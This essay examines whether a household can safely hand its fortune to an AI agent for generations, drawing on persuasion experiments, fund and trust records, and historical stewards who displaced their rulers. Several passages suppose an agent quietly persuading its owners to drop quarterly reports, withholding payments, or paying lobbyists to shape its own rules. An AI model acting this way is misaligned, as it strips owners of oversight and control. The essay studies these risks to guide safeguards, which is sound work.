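Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then discuss it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

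| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more text. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how much it persuaded people, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. People were also bad at noticing false claims. A household that asked its agent whether to change its trust deed could get forty reasons in a few minutes and have no practical way to check them.

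Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But people make some decisions, such as giving money away, before an effect can wear off. In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The charity kept that money, although some four and a half months later neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

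These people knew they were talking to someone about a particular topic. An agent might instead try to change its owner's mind without the owner noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

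Eight weeks of the chatbot's attempts at persuasion had very little effect. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, they would have moved the result by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though a more sensitive measure did detect a small shift. A single open conversation, which other participants had at the end, moved the result by 21 points. The eight-week effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention.

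People whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, so lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation. The quiet remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though they didn't trust it any less.

This is fairly good evidence that a popular chatbot can't easily change its users' politics in secret over two months. It is less reassuring about an agent that manages a family's money. The family expects such an agent to give advice about the fund, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. To gain more freedom, it could openly recommend that the family stop asking for quarterly reports, and that conversation would be closer to the one that moved opinion by 21 points. The family might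 be right to agree, since the reports are a chore and the agent may have done well.

Nobody has measured what happens when such advice continues for decades, or when children grow up with the agent that pays for their school. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week, but their participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand and knew they were in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

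A family could take the simple precaution of delaying any increase in the agent's powers for ten months and then having everyone confirm it. By then, most of the effect of one persuasive conversation should have faded, as long as the agent hasn't brought the subject up again.

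## The record of funds, trusts and family fortunes

AI agents have so far managed money for months, or for a simulated year. Human managers and trustees have done it for centuries, so their record better shows what a household could expect over a lifetime or longer. That record probably makes delegation look safer than it is, because funds that fail tend to close and disappear from the data.

### What managers charge and what they return

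French (2008), in *The Cost of Active Investing*, compared what investors in the American stock market pay in fees, expenses and trading costs with what they would pay if everybody held the whole market. Between 1980 and 2006 the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year. A household that paid this for a century would end up with about half what it would otherwise have had.

Investors as a group get no extra return for this money, because together they own the market and so can't beat it. The Tuck School of Business's *Pay to Play* reports that French calls active investing a negative-sum game, since one investor's gain is another's loss and both pay for the trades. Some of the spending is useful, because share prices mean little unless somebody works out what companies are worth. But index fund owners benefit from those prices without paying for the research.

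Few managers of American share funds seem to have enough skill to cover their costs. Fama and French (2010) reached this conclusion in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns* by comparing the funds' results with simulations in which managers differed only in luck. With fees added back, a few managers at the top did seem skilled, and a few at the bottom seemed to do worse than bad luck would explain. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

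Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, object that this method can miss skill even when some funds earn large returns for the risk they take, so there may be more good managers than Fama and French thought. But a household still wouldn't know how to find one, and in Berk and Green's model a good manager keeps the benefit of the skill.

The largest American index funds now charge roughly 0.03% to 0.05% a year, which takes less than 5% of an investment over a century. A household that only wants to keep up with other owners of listed shares can therefore already do so for very low fees, without AI.

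It is harder to know what return to expect. Sjir Hoeijmakers, a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports in *The case for investing to give later* (2020) that large American companies have returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926. Markets in some other countries did much worse, and some, like the Rio de Janeiro exchange, no longer exist. A worldwide estimate for 1900 to 2019 that tries to include these failures is about 5%. Anyone who plans on 7% is therefore assuming that their own country will be one of the successful ones. Over a century, $1 grows to about $870 at 7% and $130 at 5%.

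### Norway, Alaska and the universities

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has invested the country's oil revenue abroad since 1996, is probably the strongest example in favour of delegation. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to the public broadcaster NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.4 trillion, or nearly 4 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Managing the fund costs roughly 0.04% of its value a year.

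Norway's parliament makes the rules for its sovereign wealth fund, the finance ministry chooses an index for the fund to follow, and the central bank invests the money and may stray only a little from the index. The managers therefore have few chances to do very well or very badly. They also publish results quickly, and reported a 0.5% loss for the third quarter three weeks after it ended. The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reports that bonds lost 3.5% while shares gained 0.5%, and EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Fund Reports 278 Billion-Kroner Q3 Accounting Loss* (2026) adds that the fund did 0.18 percentage points worse than its index.

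Most Norwegians presumably never look at these figures. They don't need to, because politicians and journalists check the figures on their behalf. This is a decent answer to the problem that a contented owner has little reason to check on an agent. One household can't expect a parliament to watch its fund, but a large pool of households could pay for similar oversight.

Under a 2017 guideline, Norway's government spends about 3% of its fund in an average year, or 660 billion kroner at the fund's present size. The 3% is roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. A fund that spends its whole return after inflation keeps its purchasing power but loses share as the world economy grows. Norway's fund has grown much faster than such a fund would, partly because markets did well and partly because the government kept adding oil money. A household without a similar source of new money would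 have to spend a smaller percentage to get the same growth.

People also cite Norway because its fund worked. The Pacific island of Nauru, with about 10,000 people, saved more than A$1 billion from its phosphate mines in a trust. In 1993 Nauru paid for a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. By the early 2000s, after years of borrowing and bad property deals, most of the money had gone.

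Alaskans are more like the household that draws $100,000 a year, because they receive cash. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. For decades a formula set the amount. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half the money, so each dividend was $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee a dividend.

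In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, although the fund held more than $80 billion. Most of what the state draws from the fund now pays for government. That money helps provide schools and roads, and without it Alaskans might have to pay a state income tax, so they may not be worse off overall. But they lost control of much of the fund's income even though the fund grew as planned.

For long stretches, rich American universities have earned higher returns than either an index or a typical small investor. Piketty reported in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that from 1980 to 2010, after costs and inflation, endowments under $100 million earned 6.2% a year, those over $1 billion earned 8.8%, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to three times as much at 10.2% as at 6.2%. Piketty thought the large endowments did better because they could afford expert staff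 and unusual investments. Harvard was spending about $100 million a year on management, only about 0.3% of its endowment.

This advantage may not have lasted. In the ten years to June 2024, American endowments returned an average of 6.8% a year before inflation, while the S&P 500 returned about 13%. A mix of shares and bonds would be a fairer comparison, but cheap mixed funds also did well in that decade. Princeton University's *Endowment Value Impact of 8% Returns vs. 10.2% Returns* (2026) calculates that a $36 billion endowment that spends 5% a year would have $48.2 billion after ten years at an 8% return, instead of $59.5 billion at 10.2%, and could pay out $500 million less each year.

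### How quickly great fortunes shrink

Rich families can hire almost anyone to look after their money, yet many fall behind other fortunes. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) measures how fast this happens, using the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. It traces the families on the first list, from 1982, mainly by matching surnames. Of those 297 families, 69 still had a member on the list in 2014, and they held 39% of the wealth on it.

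Forbes stops reporting on families that leave the list, so Arnott and colleagues had to estimate how those families' fortunes changed. For the year a family left, they assumed it earned the average return of all the families that lost ground that year, and they excluded it from later years. On this estimate, the average 1982 fortune grew sixfold in 32 years, or 5.9% a year. A fund with 60% in American shares and 40% in bonds would have grown 28-fold, or 11% a year. Arnott and colleagues describe the 11% as a return after inflation, but their figures for the S&P 500 suggest it is before inflation.

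The families paid taxes, gave to charity and covered their living expenses, while the imaginary fund did none of these, so the five-point gap doesn't show that the families' managers were bad investors. A fortune could also drop off the list without shrinking, because the wealth someone needed to get on it rose from $75 million to $1.52 billion, an eightfold rise after inflation. Splitting a fortune among heirs could also remove it from the list. In 2014, a family with 25 heirs worth $1 billion each would have owned $25 billion, but none of them would have made the list.

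Arnott and colleagues also used older rich lists and found that the wealth of the ten richest families of 1918 fell by 5.3% a year relative to the average American's income, halving every 13 years, until they disappeared from the lists. John D. Rockefeller's fortune in 1918 was about 2% of the country's annual output. An equal share in 2014 would have been over $300 billion, but the only Rockefeller left on the list had about $3 billion.

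Some of this decline was deliberate. Rockefeller gave away hundreds of millions of dollars and Carnegie gave away about nine-tenths of what he had, so their descendants' smaller fortunes are poor evidence about what happens to people who try to keep everything. The richest people in any year also include many whose one company has recently done very well, and they are likely to fall back no matter who manages their money.

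More recent fortunes seem to last longer. The ten richest families of 1982 kept pace with average income until 2014, helped by an extraordinary rise in share and bond prices. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) linked parents, spouses and children and found that the order of the richest families changed less and less between 1985 and 2020. The correlation between a family's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families reached the top 100. Fernholz and Hagler warn that Forbes may simply have become better at tracking people, and that more of the rich may have died in the earlier years.

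Zheng (2021) reports that a tenth of the people on the list fall off each year. If every family had a 10% risk of falling off each year and never came back, about 2% of the 1982 families would have remained in 2018, but 20% had a relative on the list. Much of the turnover must therefore come from people near the cutoff or from deaths that leave the money in the family, while some fortunes last much longer.

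Other research finds that wealth persists for generations. The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare English surnames through records from 1858 to 2012 of what people left when they died. They found that each generation kept about 70 to 75% of the previous one's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. This fits quite well with what Arnott and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. If a family has 1,000 times the average wealth and keeps 72% of its advantage each generation, its children have about 1,000^0.72, or 145, times the average. Over a 30-year generation, that is a fall of about 6.2% a year, close to the rates for the old American fortunes. After five generations the descendants still have about four times the average, but they have lost nearly all of the founder's share.

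Most of the families Clark and Cummins studied were never that rich, so this is only a rough comparison. But it suggests that descendants can keep living well for a very long time while the family loses most of its share of wealth, much like the household that keeps $2 million and gives the rest away.

An accumulating agent could prevent some of these losses. Arnott and colleagues list ten causes, including fees, taxes, charity, lawsuits, spending, chasing last year's best investments and dividing the money among heirs. They suppose for illustration that each costs 1% a year, which would turn a 5% return into a 5% loss. An agent with firm instructions could hold an index fund, limit spending and keep the fund undivided, but it would still owe tax.

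The family would also keep growing. If the number of descendants doubles every 30 years and each branch wants $100,000 a year, total spending rises by about 2.3% a year. At a 5% return, the original household would then need to set aside about $3.7 million instead of $2 million, which a $10 million fund could cover.

### Trusts that were meant to outlast their founders

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to this plan. According to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia after a French mathematician joked that Franklin would like the idea of letting money grow for centuries. The cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city could then spend £100,000 on public works, and the rest would grow to about £4 million over the next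 hundred years.

In 1990 Franklin's fund for Boston held $5 million and his fund for Philadelphia held $2.3 million. His target for each city was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. Boston's fund grew by about 3.5% a year over the two centuries, not counting what the city took out halfway. Apprenticeships died out, few people wanted the loans on Franklin's terms, and the managers had to find other uses for the money.

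Franklin's gift survived for 200 years and did some good. Over that period, Boston's fund grew about 1,100-fold in dollar terms while the American economy grew roughly 30,000-fold, so the fund shrank by about 96% relative to the economy.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to accumulate until all his sons and grandsons then living had died, after which the eldest male descendants would get it. His family sued, but the courts upheld the will. Some people calculated that the fortune could eventually pass £100 million, and worried that it could make its owners dangerously powerful. In 1800 Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act, which in most cases stopped people from letting income accumulate for more than 21 years after their death.

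The act didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust ran until the last grandson died in 1856. At 4% a year it should have reached about £6 million, but legal costs and poor management used up so much that the heirs received little more than the original sum.

A trust in the United States did even worse. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an online exchange between the writer Gwern Branwen and Philip Trammell, mentions the trust of Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron. Burt made most of his heirs wait for their inheritance until 21 years after his last surviving grandchild died. By Branwen's estimate, the trustees turned about $400 million in today's money into $100 million in just over 90 years, with only small payouts and no great scandal. If the trust had earned 5% a year after inflation, it would have grown to more than $35 billion.

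The law also limits how long founders can control property after they die. Since the seventeenth century, English courts have applied a rule against perpetuities, which American states adopted. Roughly, a trust must settle who finally owns its property within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when it began. Thellusson and Burt both drafted their wills to last about as long as such limits allowed, but Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts to accumulate for 500 to 1,000 years for the benefit of Pennsylvania. In 1979 Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the accumulation and had the income paid out.

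Many places have since relaxed these limits. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983. A federal tax exemption introduced in 1986 made very long family trusts more valuable, and states began to compete for the business. More than half of the states have abolished the rule or extended the period, in some cases to 1,000 years. Britain has let most new private trusts accumulate for up to 125 years since 2010, though charities still face a 21-year limit.

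In South Dakota today, a household could therefore set up a trust that can accumulate wealth forever. But the oldest modern trusts of this kind are only about 40 years old, and a later legislature could change the rules again. If the plan worked, these trusts would come to own a large part of the economy, which would give legislators more reason to change the rules.

### The yearly chance of losing the fund

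Trustees can also keep the money and gradually change what it is for. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Brian Galle combined data on the donors behind American foundations with the foundations' tax returns, and found that administrative costs relative to grants rose by about 12% as soon as the last living donor died. A foundation that had spent 10 cents on administration for every dollar of grants would then spend about 11. The change is small, but its timing suggests that managers behave differently once the donors can no longer object.

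Hoeijmakers estimated the yearly risks of investing money now to give away later. He put the risk of losing the money outright between 0.1%, based on the chance of a global catastrophe, and 4%, the rate at which American nonprofits close. He thought the true figure was much nearer 0.1%. His best guess for value drift, which includes trustees turning to less valuable purposes, was 2%, though he was very unsure of it. Surveys of individual donors in the effective altruism movement suggested about 10% a year, but the rate should be lower for a trust with several trustees.

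Small differences in these rates matter a great deal over a century.

| Yearly chance of failure | Basis for the figure | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hoeijmakers' lower limit for loss | 90% |
| 0.5% | Trammell's illustration for endowments | 61% |
| 2% | Hoeijmakers' guess for drift alone | 13% |
| 4% | Closure rate of American nonprofits | 2% |

Later in 2020, Founders Pledge's full study treated these risks as less important than investment returns and the chance to learn about better causes. It argued that a well-designed fund could mostly avoid them, for example by having a legal duty to give to charity. But its main model covered only ten years. With a 2% yearly risk of failure, a fund has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only about a 13% chance of lasting a hundred, so the risk matters much more to a household planning for a century.

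Most endowments that people meant to be permanent are gone. Trammell argues that this is weaker evidence against endowments lasting than it seems, because one event can destroy many of them at once. Suppose the only danger to Islamic charitable endowments, or waqfs, is a conquest that wipes out every waqf in the region, and that such a conquest has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Each waqf then has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if a billion waqfs had existed and one conquest had destroyed them all, it would be a mistake to conclude that each had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting that long.

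Branwen replies that the endowments had separate managers, tasks and property, so the failure of so many is still some evidence of how durable they are. He adds that temples, monasteries and family foundations were nearly all meant to last, and that old Oxford and Cambridge endowments survived because England had unusually stable institutions. Trammell is right that a thousand failures in one conquest count as little more than one failure. But a household that loses its fund loses just as much when everyone else's fund fails at the same time.

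Spreading money among several trusts gives a household only limited protection. Suppose it divides its fund among ten trusts in different countries, each with a 2% yearly chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one trust lasts a century is about 76%, compared with 13% for a single trust, but the household still loses 87% of the money on average. If one war, one change in tax law or one fault in a shared AI system can destroy all ten, the chance that any survives stays much closer to 13%.

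A family will certainly notice if the $100,000 due from its fund doesn't arrive, and its members can sue. A charity lacks this protection because its beneficiaries may never know what its founder wanted. But the family is much less likely to notice if the trustees slowly lose the other $8 million.

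## Historical cases of landowners, rulers and their stewards

In the eighteenth century, landed aristocracies owned much of the productive property in Europe. They lived on rent while tenants and stewards did the work, and in many countries they also ran the government. People would be in much the same position if they owned all the capital and AI did all the work. Yet within a century or two of the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracies had lost their dominance, in some countries without any violence. Some writers on AI expect human owners to lose theirs too, even if they start out owning all the capital and nobody steals from them.

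### Why owning the land wasn't enough

On this view, the main problem was that industrialisation changed what counted as capital. Capital had mostly meant farmland, whose yield was steady and easy to judge. Factories, mines and railways could grow much faster than farms, and owners of farmland had no automatic claim on them.

A landowner couldn't sell some land and buy a piece of every new business, the way people now buy an index fund, because many of the best businesses weren't for sale. An industrialist might borrow enough for one mill, use its profits to build a second, and never need an outside investor. Until 1825, British law also restricted companies with tradable shares unless Parliament or the Crown had approved them, and most companies couldn't offer limited liability until 1855. Before then, a landowner could safely buy canal or railway shares, but if he became a partner in a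 cotton mill that failed, he could lose his estate to its creditors.

Landowners also found it hard to charge industrialists the full value they got from the land, so gains went to these newcomers. Suppose a farmer pays £100 a year for a field, and the landlord gladly accepts a mill owner's offer of £150. If the mill earns £1,000 a year before rent, its owner keeps £850 and can build another. A landlord who knew farming well had no way to estimate the mill's earnings. Even if he had known them, he couldn't have held out for much more rent, because many landlords had suitable fields and few people could run a mill.

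Finally, an investor with small stakes in hundreds of firms can't follow what happens inside any of them, while each manager spends all day on one. Owners may therefore lose control of the firms' decisions well before they lose their wealth.

### What happened in Britain

British landowners kept their lead for much longer than this argument might suggest. The historian Evans finds that the greatest of them, who each owned more than about 10,000 acres, strengthened their position in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution, partly at the expense of smaller landowners. They used professional stewards, who pressed tenants to farm better. The historian William Rubinstein argued that the greatest landowners remained richer than the richest businessmen until 1914, about 150 years after the first cotton mills.

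By the late 1920s, Britain's landowners had fallen behind. In *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, Scott (2021) used a tax office list of everyone who declared an income above £50,000 in 1928/9, roughly equivalent to a fortune of £1 million. The shipping owner John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, came first with £1,553,000 a year. The richest aristocrats, the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, came seventh and eighth with £360,000 and £336,000. Of the 297 people whose source of wealth Scott could identify, only about 28 were landowners.

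Some landowners did very well out of industry because it needed things they already owned. English law generally gave a landowner the coal under his fields. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff, and the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster owned whole districts of London. The typical squire had fields and cottages but no coal or docks. Nobody seems to have counted how many landowners made money from industry, but a government survey in 1873 gives a rough idea of how few could have made a great deal. About 2,500 people received £3,000 or more a year in rent from land, but only 16 received more than £100,000, although the survey missed much of the rent from cities.

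Scott finds that millionaires clustered in industries such as tobacco, brewing and shipping, where cartels, mergers and other barriers kept competitors out, so the new fortunes weren't simply a reward for backing the most productive new industries. Eight such industries produced 42% of the millionaires outside landowning but only 15.5% of business profits. About three-quarters of all the millionaires he identified helped run a business, and many belonged to their firms' founding families. An outside investor would have struggled to buy into those profits early on, which supports the claim that owners can't easily invest in everything.

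### Farm prices, taxes and bad investments

The best-known account of the decline is David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), which covers about 7,000 landowning men and their families. It attributes much of the decline to farm prices. According to a review in the New York Review of Books, railways reached the North American prairies in the late 1870s, and cheap wheat arrived in Britain just as harvests there were failing. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value over the following decades.

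Bond and Morton (2023) question how much this hurt the richest families. For *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, they collected the official value of what 3,074 hereditary peers left when they died. They found no fall during the farming slump and no reliable link between peers' wealth and land prices. Serious decline began with peers who inherited their titles from the early 1920s onwards. They infer that many peers had already moved a good part of their money out of land.

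However, their figures leave out property tied up in family settlements, which included most of the land on the great estates. A duke whose settled farms had lost half their value could still look just as rich in these records. The government also kept making businessmen into peers. In an earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2022) report that these new peers were much richer than the old landed ones and so hid some of the decline between the wars. Cannadine could therefore be right about the squires, and about land, even if peers' personal fortunes held up.

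Taxes probably did more damage to the largest fortunes. The table shows how much an estate would have lost if it had paid the top rate of death duty on everything once every 30 years.

| Year | Top rate of death duty | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1920 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 65% | 3.4% |
| 1950 | 80% | 5.2% |

At the 1950 rate, a family that earned 5% a year and spent nothing would still have become poorer. Few families paid this much, because the top rate applied only to the largest estates and families gave property away early, set up trusts or turned their estates into companies. The economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32% of the apparent decline in the fortunes of the richest Britons up to 1992. Still, *Loaded, landed and out of luck* (Rubinstein, 2004) concludes that taxation largely determined what happened to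 the rich in the twentieth century.

Landowners lost most to politics in Ireland, where the British government helped tenants buy their farms. By 1914 this policy had affected the owners of about 11 million acres, according to The Spectator (1990). Those landlords were paid, but Russian landowners got nothing when the Bolsheviks took their estates in 1917. Looking only at Britain therefore makes the aristocracy's prospects seem better than they were.

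Some landowners also invested badly, though not always from ignorance. In *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* (1991), F. M. L. Thompson quotes two who recognised early that land was a poor investment. In 1847 the banker and landowner Evelyn Denison planned to sell land because he didn't think it "worth while to keep a security paying 2 per cent". Four years later Lord Monson told his son "what an infernal bore is landed property" and hoped his future daughter-in-law would bring government bonds. Most families kept their land, partly because it also brought status and influence over elections. Scott reports that they mainly sold after the First World War, when prices had already fallen a long way, and that the families that had diversified earlier were more likely to stay rich.

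Nobody has worked out how much of the loss came from each cause, but the evidence suggests that wars and taxes were the main causes after 1914. The share of British wealth held by the whole top 1% fell from about 70% around 1900 to below 20% in the early 1980s, and peers' fortunes followed the same path, perhaps a little more steeply. If poor investment had been the main cause, businessmen should have gained what the aristocrats lost. Before 1914, the growth of industry reduced landowners' share of wealth without making the greatest of them poorer.

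### Wealth, share and power

According to Piketty, farmland fell from more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 to a small fraction of it by 1910. Landowners therefore lost share while the greatest of them grew richer. Their absolute wealth fell later. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average peer's fortune dropped from more than £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million. The average fortune has since recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to average incomes. Even at the low point, a typical peer left the equivalent of more than £1 million.

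They lost power more completely. In 1870 landowners filled most of the House of Commons, nearly all of the House of Lords and most cabinets, and they ran the counties as magistrates. By 1911 elected councils had taken over the counties and the Lords could no longer veto laws. Reviewing Cannadine's book in the London Review of Books, the historian Lawrence Stone described a Duke of Buccleuch whose political influence was "nil", though he still moved between three great country houses much as his ancestors had.

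Many households with limited wants would accept the duke's position, but it is risky. He kept his houses only because voters and ministers let him. They had already raised death duties to 80%, and the House of Lords could not stop them.

Stewards ran the estates for generations but played almost no part in this decline. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, tax collectors and voters, so the British case is weak evidence about disloyal agents. It is also a poor guide to loyal ones, because the aristocrats couldn't own industrialists. If they had held 60% of the country's capital and 60% of its talented industrialists had worked only to enrich them, much less wealth would have gone to newcomers. An accumulating AI agent is supposed to make something like that possible.

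### Agents who displaced their rulers

Rulers have sometimes lost nearly all their power and wealth to the people who worked for them. In the kingdom of the Franks, which covered much of modern France and western Germany, officials called mayors of the palace gradually took over from the Merovingian kings. Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, describes a king who sat on the throne and gave ambassadors answers that others had written for him. The king owned only one country house, which brought in a small income, and otherwise depended on an allowance that the mayor paid at his own discretion.

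In 751 Pepin, the mayor of the palace, had the last Merovingian king shaved and sent to a monastery, and became king himself. Einhard served Pepin's son Charlemagne, so he had reason to make the old dynasty look useless, but earlier events support his claim that its kings had little power. When one of them died in 737, Pepin's father, Charles Martel, left the throne empty and governed without a king until he died four years later.

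The king couldn't take back the land and revenue that paid the warriors, and they were loyal to the person who rewarded them. A household that receives $100,000 a year from an AI agent could be in the king's position if the agent also controlled the rest of the fund. The household would still receive its payments, but the agent could stop them.

The mayors were more than hired servants who turned on their employer. They led powerful noble families with their own land and followers, and had competed with other nobles for the job. The title of king also protected the Merovingians for a long time. Around 656 an earlier mayor tried to put his own son on the throne, and both soon died. The family didn't try again for almost a century.

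The Mamluks of Egypt are closer to designed agents. Muslim rulers bought boys, mostly Turks from the Central Asian steppes, and trained them as soldiers who had no local relatives to favour. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares them with AI systems, describes two safeguards meant to stop the soldiers from founding dynasties. A mamluk's sons couldn't become mamluks because they were born free, and his land went back to the state when he died.

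Neither safeguard protected the ruler's heir. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub gave his mamluks most of the income from land and put his confidants in the best positions. *The Mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2011) explains that they felt loyal to him personally, not to his family. He died in 1249, during a French crusade. His son Turanshah arrived to take over and threatened to replace his father's commanders, and in May 1250 they killed him. They recognised the late sultan's widow, Shajar al-Durr, as ruler, but by July, the historian Holt recounts, Aybak, a mamluk, had replaced her.

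Turanshah couldn't regain control of the army because he had no other force strong enough to make it obey, and his threats alerted its commanders before he could act on them. The Mamluks then ruled for 267 years and took control of buying and training their own successors. The rule against dynasties also soon failed, and the descendants of one mamluk, Qalawun, held the throne for most of the century after 1279.

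Historians disagree about how united al-Salih's elite regiment was, and free-born commanders also competed for power during the crisis. Even so, a household faces a similar danger, because an agent could serve the founder faithfully for 40 years without ever learning to care what the founder's children want. The founder could test for this by letting the children give the agent real orders, including unwelcome ones, while still alive and able to replace it.

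### The East India Company's employees

The East India Company, a London trading firm, paid junior clerks in Asia as little as £5 a year. It let its employees there trade for themselves between Asian ports but kept the trade with Europe for itself. A letter from London took about six months to reach Bengal, so the directors waited a year or more for an answer.

The English East India Company let its employees trade privately, and this worked quite well for a long time. The economic historian Santhi Hejeebu argues that the right to trade privately made a job with the Company so valuable that employees feared dismissal. The sociologist Emily Erikson finds that captains pursuing their own profits discovered ports and markets that the Company could then use. In effect, the owners let their agents keep some of the gains and got better work in return.

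The bargain broke down once the employees had an army. In 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, installed another and received about £234,000 in gifts. Employees then claimed the Company's exemption from local tolls for their private trade. When a later ruler, Mir Qasim, objected, they went to war and replaced him too. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, yet by 1772 it was nearly bankrupt and had to ask the British government for a loan.

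The directors could dismiss an employee but could not recover a fortune that had already reached England. Some employees used these fortunes to gain influence over the Company. In 1763 Clive spent around £100,000 on shares and divided them among friends so that they could vote in the election of directors. An AI agent that could own property might similarly pay lobbyists or lawyers to shape the rules it works under.

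Parliament brought the Company's employees under control, but eventually took control from the shareholders as well. From 1834 the Company no longer traded and mainly governed India for Britain, while its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5%, about £630,000 a year. The payments continued until 1874, long after the Company had lost India, and the government then bought the shares for twice their face value. Indian taxpayers bore the cost. The shareholders had no power left, but they still received a steady income, which is what a household with limited wants is after, because a state that could have stopped paying chose to keep its promise.

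### Shareholders who own but don't control

Modern shareholders are the largest group of owners who leave decisions to others. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American non-financial companies. They judged that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge management. AT&T's largest shareholder owned less than 1% of its stock.

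Berle and Means worried that managers would run these companies for their own benefit. Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein found that pay for the five best-paid executives at each American public company added up to about 10% of the companies' combined profits from 2001 to 2003, up from 5% a decade earlier. But shareholders still get most of the profits. In 2024 the companies in the S&P 500 paid out roughly $1.6 trillion in dividends and share buybacks, while their chief executives probably received around $10 billion in total.

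This is the best evidence that owners can give up nearly all control and still collect the gains, at least for a century. These owners depend on protections that other people provide, and they benefit even if they never read an annual report. Courts punish managers who steal, rivals can buy a badly run company and replace its managers, and companies that treat investors poorly find it harder to raise money.

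People who invest through index funds have since handed their votes to fund managers as well. The three largest index fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Those managers, the judges and the rival bidders are all human. If AI systems took over all these jobs, the protections would work only if the systems enforced rules against one another for people who could no longer follow the details.

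### States that live on oil

Some governments get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare them with governments and companies that would live on the output of AI. A ruler who can sell oil needs an oilfield, some engineers and enough soldiers to guard it, and so has less reason than a ruler who depends on taxes to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the reasons to invest in people in much the same way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen gradually, without a sudden takeover.

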